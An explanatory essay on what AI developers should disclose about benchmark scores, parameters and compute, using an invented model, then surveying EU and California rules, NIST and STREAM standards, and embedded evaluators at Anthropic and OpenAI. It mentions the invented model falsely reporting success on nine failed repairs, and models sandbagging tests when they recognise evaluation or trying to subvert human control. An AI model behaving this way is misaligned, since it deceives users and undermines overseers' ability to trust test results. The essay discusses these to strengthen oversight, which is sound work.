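Suppose a company announces Alder 2, a model with 1.2 trillion parameters that scores 91% on FixIt-200, a test of 200 software repairs. Its rival, Birch, scores 84%. Everything in this example is invented.

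| Item | What the developer states | Entry for Alder 2 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact name, and whether customers can use it | A September preview that never went on sale |
| Prompt | Full text, including any solved examples | Published; no solved examples |
| Attempts | Number per task, and the rule for combining them | Four; one success is enough |
| Tools and scaffold | Everything the model could use | Command line and open web, in the company's own scaffold |
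| Effort | Setting, and average tokens per attempt | Maximum; 400,000 tokens |
| Cost | Average per task, counting every attempt | $40 |
| Questions | Number in the test, and any left out | 200; none left out |
| Uncertainty | 95% range, and number of repeat runs | ±4 points; no repeat runs |
| Contamination | Checks made, and what they found | The model copied published solutions to 12 tasks |
| Rival | A fresh run under the same conditions | None; the company copied Birch's 84% from an old announcement |
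| Parameters | Total and active | 1.2 trillion and 30 billion |
| Training compute | Amount for each stage, and the accounting rule | 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, excluding a larger model that wrote training text |
| Budgets | Scores at three or more costs per task | Not tested before launch |
| Elicitation | Staff time and methods used on each model | Six engineers for three weeks on Alder 2; no time on Birch |
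| Failures | Number and kinds, with a random sample | 18 tasks; no sample published |
| Unreleased models | Best internal score under the same conditions | 84%, with one attempt at $10 per task |

Testing a rival model under the same conditions should mean giving it the same tools, number of attempts and spending limit. The evaluator can still let each developer supply its own prompt and scaffold.

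The compute entry needs an accounting rule because several honest totals are possible. In this example, Alder 2 learned from 20 trillion tokens in pretraining. A larger model with 200 billion active parameters wrote 3 trillion of them. Alder 2 then generated and trained on 5 trillion tokens of its own attempts during reinforcement learning. The operations are:

- Pretraining: 6 × 30 billion × 20 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁴
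- Reinforcement learning: 8 × 30 billion × 5 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁴
- Writing synthetic text: 2 × 200 billion × 3 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁴

The total is 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the larger model on 25 trillion tokens took another 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company could therefore report 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by counting only pretraining, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by counting everything, including the larger model. If developers list each stage separately, readers can choose the total that fits their question.

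### How the headline changes

An evaluator who sees the completed form can ask for another run. The table removes the advantages one at a time.

| Conditions | Alder 2's score |
|---|---|
| As announced | 91% |
| One attempt per task instead of four | 82% |
| Also without web access | 76% |
| Also with the version on sale | 71% |

Under the last set of conditions, Alder 2 spends $10 per task and Birch scores 74% for the same money. Alder 2 alone solves 17 of the tasks, and Birch alone solves 23. The standard error of the difference is 3.2 points, so Birch's three-point lead is too small to show which model is better. The evaluator then varies the spending limit, still with one attempt per task:

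| Limit per task | Alder 2 | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 60% | 67% |
| $10 | 71% | 74% |
| $40 | 79% | 77% |

If the models disagree on about a fifth of the tasks each time, only the seven-point gap at $2 exceeds two standard errors. Birch is probably the better choice for a customer with a small budget, but the test can't show which model is better at higher budgets.

Developers should also disclose how their models fail. At $10 per task, the version of Alder 2 on sale fails 58 repairs and falsely reports success to the user in nine of them. A customer without their own tests would accept those nine.

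A fair headline for a buyer would be "Alder 2 completes 71% of FixIt-200 repairs in one attempt at $10 each, about level with Birch." An official who wants to know what the company can do needs a headline about its unreleased model, which scores 84% under the same conditions. The original announcement overstated the product's score by 20 points and left out the company's strongest system.

Small developers could object to the cost of such runs. Running 200 tasks at spending limits of $2, $10 and $40 per task costs up to $10,400 for each model, or $20,800 for two. Tests of long tasks can cost more, as ARC Prize's $26,000 run with GPT-6 Astra did. A sensible rule would require developers to do a new run of a rival's model only if they claim to beat it. A start-up could then publish its own score and conditions for almost nothing, and an open-weight developer could leave further testing to others.

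### Disclosure duties in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to document some of the information evaluators need. Under Annex XI of the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider of a general-purpose model must record its architecture, number of parameters, training compute, training time and energy use. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also describe its evaluation methods and results. The provider gives this file to the European AI Office or national authorities on request, so the public may never see it. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter file, which also includes the number of parameters. Many open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from both requirements.

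The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. On its documentation form, providers give the total parameter count to at least two significant figures, though they may give downstream companies a range instead. They also report training compute and explain how they measured it. For models with systemic risk, a separate chapter calls for strong elicitation and, in many cases, independent outside evaluators.

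Under these European documents, an official would learn that Alder 2 has 1.2 trillion parameters, but the company wouldn't specifically have to disclose that 30 billion are active. Nor would it have to print the number of attempts, the cost or the rival's test conditions beside an advertised score. Under the code, companies should publish summaries of their safety reports where these help to manage systemic risk, a much narrower purpose than helping buyers compare products.

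California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires more public disclosure, but of different information. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must include the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and outside evaluators' role. The law doesn't require developers to disclose parameter counts, total compute or the conditions behind benchmark scores. Developers can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

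Singer and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify." Companies choose their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies get powers to check it. They think California still needs to strengthen its evaluation system. Verification is the weaker part for now, because a transparency report can meet every legal requirement without including any results that an outsider could recalculate.

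Timing is another weakness. SB 53 requires public reports when a model is released, although large developers must also send the state summaries of risks from models they use internally. OpenAI has asked to strengthen the law by extending it to frontier models during training and evaluation. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants developers to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would help officials learn about dangerous incidents, but they still wouldn't know how capable an unreleased model is if no incident occurs.

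### Voluntary reporting standards

Technical guidance comes closer to the part of the form about scores. In January 2026, NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, introduced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft's three parts cover choosing benchmarks that suit a test's purpose, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The guide is voluntary, covers only automated benchmarks and concentrates on capability, so a developer could follow it and still say little about a model's reliability. It also doesn't cover the model's size or training compute.

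NIST AI 800-3 applies a statistical method called a generalised linear mixed model to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method estimates how much of the variation comes from the models and how much from the questions, and in many cases it gave more precise uncertainty ranges than current techniques. Evaluators need the results for each question to use it, which is a good reason to require developers to disclose those as well as the total.

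NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, published its own best practices in July. The document doesn't cover how to build a test, how to interpret the results, or deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards. It refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents, such as reliability and scaffold design. It therefore omits much of what now matters in a launch, since companies increasingly advertise long tasks that models complete with tools.

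The most detailed checklist for a developer's own report is STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. The first version, from August 2025, deals with chemical and biological risks. Its criteria cover how a test relates to a real threat, how the testers scored it, which version of the model they used, how they elicited its abilities, and how the model's results compare with people's. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) assigns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it, and none for failing to.

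STREAM can also be applied to reports that companies have already published. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against it to find where developers could most easily improve. STREAM would catch many of the omissions in Alder 2's announcement if FixIt-200 were a biology test. It was not designed for comparing products, so it doesn't require developers to test a rival at the same cost, and it doesn't cover parameters or training compute.

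An evaluator who combined the European file with a version of STREAM that covers every subject would have most of the disclosure form. They would mainly need to add active parameters, cost, scores at several budgets, new runs of rival models, and results for stronger internal models.

### Trade secrets and help for competitors

Developers can reasonably object to publishing everything. Details of a model's architecture or training could save a competitor months of work, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as commercially sensitive. Some details could also help people misuse a model.

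The objection applies to only a few lines of the form. A competitor who knows that Alder 2 made four attempts at each repair learns almost nothing about how to build it. Parameter counts and compute reveal more, but Moonshot AI publishes total and active parameter counts for its Kimi models and still competes with companies that keep theirs secret. Disclosing a range would protect some of the commercial value and rule out the worst guesses. Even a range as wide as 1 to 3 trillion parameters would greatly improve on the outside estimates for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

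Developers can disclose more sensitive entries to fewer people. PulseAugur, a news aggregator, summarises a METR proposal for tiers of disclosure, in which a company shares some facts with governments, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary instead of the public. METR also acknowledged that disclosure rules might discourage companies from looking for risks. The remedy is to require the test itself, so that a company can't avoid an unwelcome result by not running it.

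An intermediary must be able to keep secrets. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. No procedure removes the risk of a leak, but a company already accepts that risk with its own staff and suppliers.

The tiers have worked at least once for unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought. METR stated that, apart from cases noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Direct competitors can therefore submit to the same outside assessment.

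### Why a completed form is not enough

Developers write their own disclosures, and a true statement can still give the wrong impression. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR found a central estimate just below two in the private version, where Anthropic also considered an overall figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

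The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader could have taken "not yet" to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and no question on a disclosure form would have revealed the difference.

Access also let METR challenge one of Anthropic's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning. After reviewing the company's February report, METR expected Anthropic to change the public text. Outside reviewers can thus correct what a company publishes as well as comment on it.

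Some information is available only inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testers who see only the final version of a model, shortly before release, couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. An outside tester can't tell from a finished model whether the company monitors it everywhere staff use it. Apollo sells evaluation services and would gain from their wider use, but its argument about timing doesn't depend on its credibility.

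A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. If a model deliberately underperforms on a test of hacking ability, its score will be too low even if every line of the disclosure form is accurate.

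Evaluators can't rule out that a model performs differently when it detects a test, but with access they can look for signs of it. They can read the unedited chain of thought for mentions of being tested. They can compare the model's test results with records of ordinary work inside the company, which looks less like a test. They can also test versions saved at different points in training and look for an unexplained drop in score. None of these methods is perfect, since the chain of thought may omit what influenced the answer.

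### METR's terms at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR staff "employee-like access". Six of them have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, although those examiners have legal powers and METR is there by invitation.

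METR decides what to publish. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing the contents. The architecture category could well cover a parameter count, so an evaluator might learn a model's size but be unable to share it.

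METR's first large report based on this kind of access came three weeks later. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and held around 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

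Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This right was broader than the one in Anthropic's October announcement. The assessment states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of data are missing.

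Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which makes its independence important. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access and tokens. Bot Mutiny adds that one team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions, a risk that a regulator with a legal right to enter wouldn't face.

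### The four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce), but their tasks are narrower than Altman's promise suggested.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
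| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with access for specified tasks |
| Goodfire | Studying models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a planned test of its monitoring | Access to one selected run in the first phase |
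| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI give OpenAI considerable influence over what the public learns. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

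Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar conditions and states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will study at least one internal-only model. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce can publish results only for released models. That restriction keeps the performance of stronger unreleased models off the disclosure form, although it is the information officials most need and can't get elsewhere.

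Transluce can partly compensate for the limits on its access by describing them. It will publish which access requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its findings. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx thinks informal conversations matter because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

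All four assessments cover behaviour, safeguards and monitoring, not OpenAI's advertised benchmark scores, parameter counts or training compute. Investors shouldn't treat the presence of independent experts inside OpenAI as confirmation of the figures in its next launch.

### Anthropic's proposal for regular public measures

A company could also regularly publish a few figures about its internal work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three: how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic published its own figures with the proposal. It estimated that in the week of 13 to 20 July, AI-driven work used about 12% of its research compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety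 Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

These measures could give early warning of a change that would not appear in any launch announcement. If the AI-driven share rose from 12% to 40% in six months, outsiders would have reason to expect faster progress even before a new model appeared. But a percentage doesn't show the amount of compute. A company whose safety share stays at 6% while its total compute triples has also tripled its safety compute. A single week may also be atypical, for instance if a large training run started or ended in it.

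Companies may game any figure that affects their reputation. A company could raise the share of compute it reports spending on safety by relabelling work that improves both safety and performance, or by doing more safety work during the week the figure covers. Fixed definitions and a reporting period chosen afterwards by an outsider would make this harder. An audit would help most. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, so the 6% is still the company's own estimate.

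Benchmark scores need a different safeguard, because a developer can train a model for a known test. NIST has set up a voluntary programme that tests models submitted by outsiders on unseen data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will grow in four phases, and that NIST warned against reading too much into early results from a small number of tests. Hidden questions stop a developer from training on the answers, but the developer can still prepare for the general type of question. Replacing some of the tests each year would reduce that advantage, but it would also make scores from different years harder to compare.

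### Which requirements to impose first

An evaluator with limited influence should start with the requirements that give the most information for the least trouble. The order below is a judgement and would change with the reader's purpose.

| Rank | Requirement | Information gained | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version, prompt, attempts, tools, effort, cost and number of questions for every advertised score | Very high | Under a day; the developer already has the facts |
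| 2 | Total and active parameters, and compute by stage | Moderate | Little work, but some loss of secrecy |
| 3 | Best score from any unreleased model | High for officials | One extra run, and a sensitive answer |
| 4 | Results for each question, and a random sample of failures | High for specialists | Low, unless the questions must stay secret |
| 5 | Fresh rival runs at three budgets | High for buyers | Thousands of dollars or more |
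| 6 | Contamination checks with new questions | Moderate to high | Weeks of expert work |
| 7 | Elicitation records, and an outside attempt to get a better result | High for dangerous abilities | Weeks of skilled work for each model |
| 8 | Evaluators inside the company | Highest | Months of work, security checks and shared secrets |

The conditions of a score come first because they explain most of the error in a typical headline, and a developer that can't supply them doesn't know what its own score means. In the Alder 2 example, readers can find all three causes of the 20-point fall in the lines on version, attempts and tools.

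Parameter count and compute are weak evidence of capability, but they rank second among the disclosures because they take minutes to report and outsiders waste a great deal of effort guessing them when they are missing. If a developer can show that an exact figure would help competitors, it could publish a range and give the regulator the exact figure, which would preserve most of the benefit.

An unreleased model's score is more useful to a government than a new test of a rival's model, because outside testers cannot obtain that score themselves. A buyer would find the rival's result more useful. The developer can give the unreleased model's score to the regulator in confidence, which also keeps the safety report from advertising the next product.

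Contamination checks rank below runs of rival models because good new questions are expensive to write, and scores can fall just as much because the new questions are harder as because the old answers leaked. Elicitation should rank higher when a company cites a failed test as evidence that its model is safe. If the company spent three weeks improving the model's score on software repairs and one afternoon on a hacking test, the hacking result is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve.

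Embedded evaluators provide the most information, but they are the hardest requirement to extend beyond a few companies. Six people working for four months is two years of skilled labour for one assessment. Massachusetts legislators have considered requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks, a proposal that put Anthropic at odds with Google and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. If these assessments took as long as Apollo's, a large developer would have evaluators in its offices all year. That is a reasonable demand of a company with thousands of employees and models that can break into other organisations' computers. For a start-up with 20 people, the requirements in the first four rows of the table would usually be enough.
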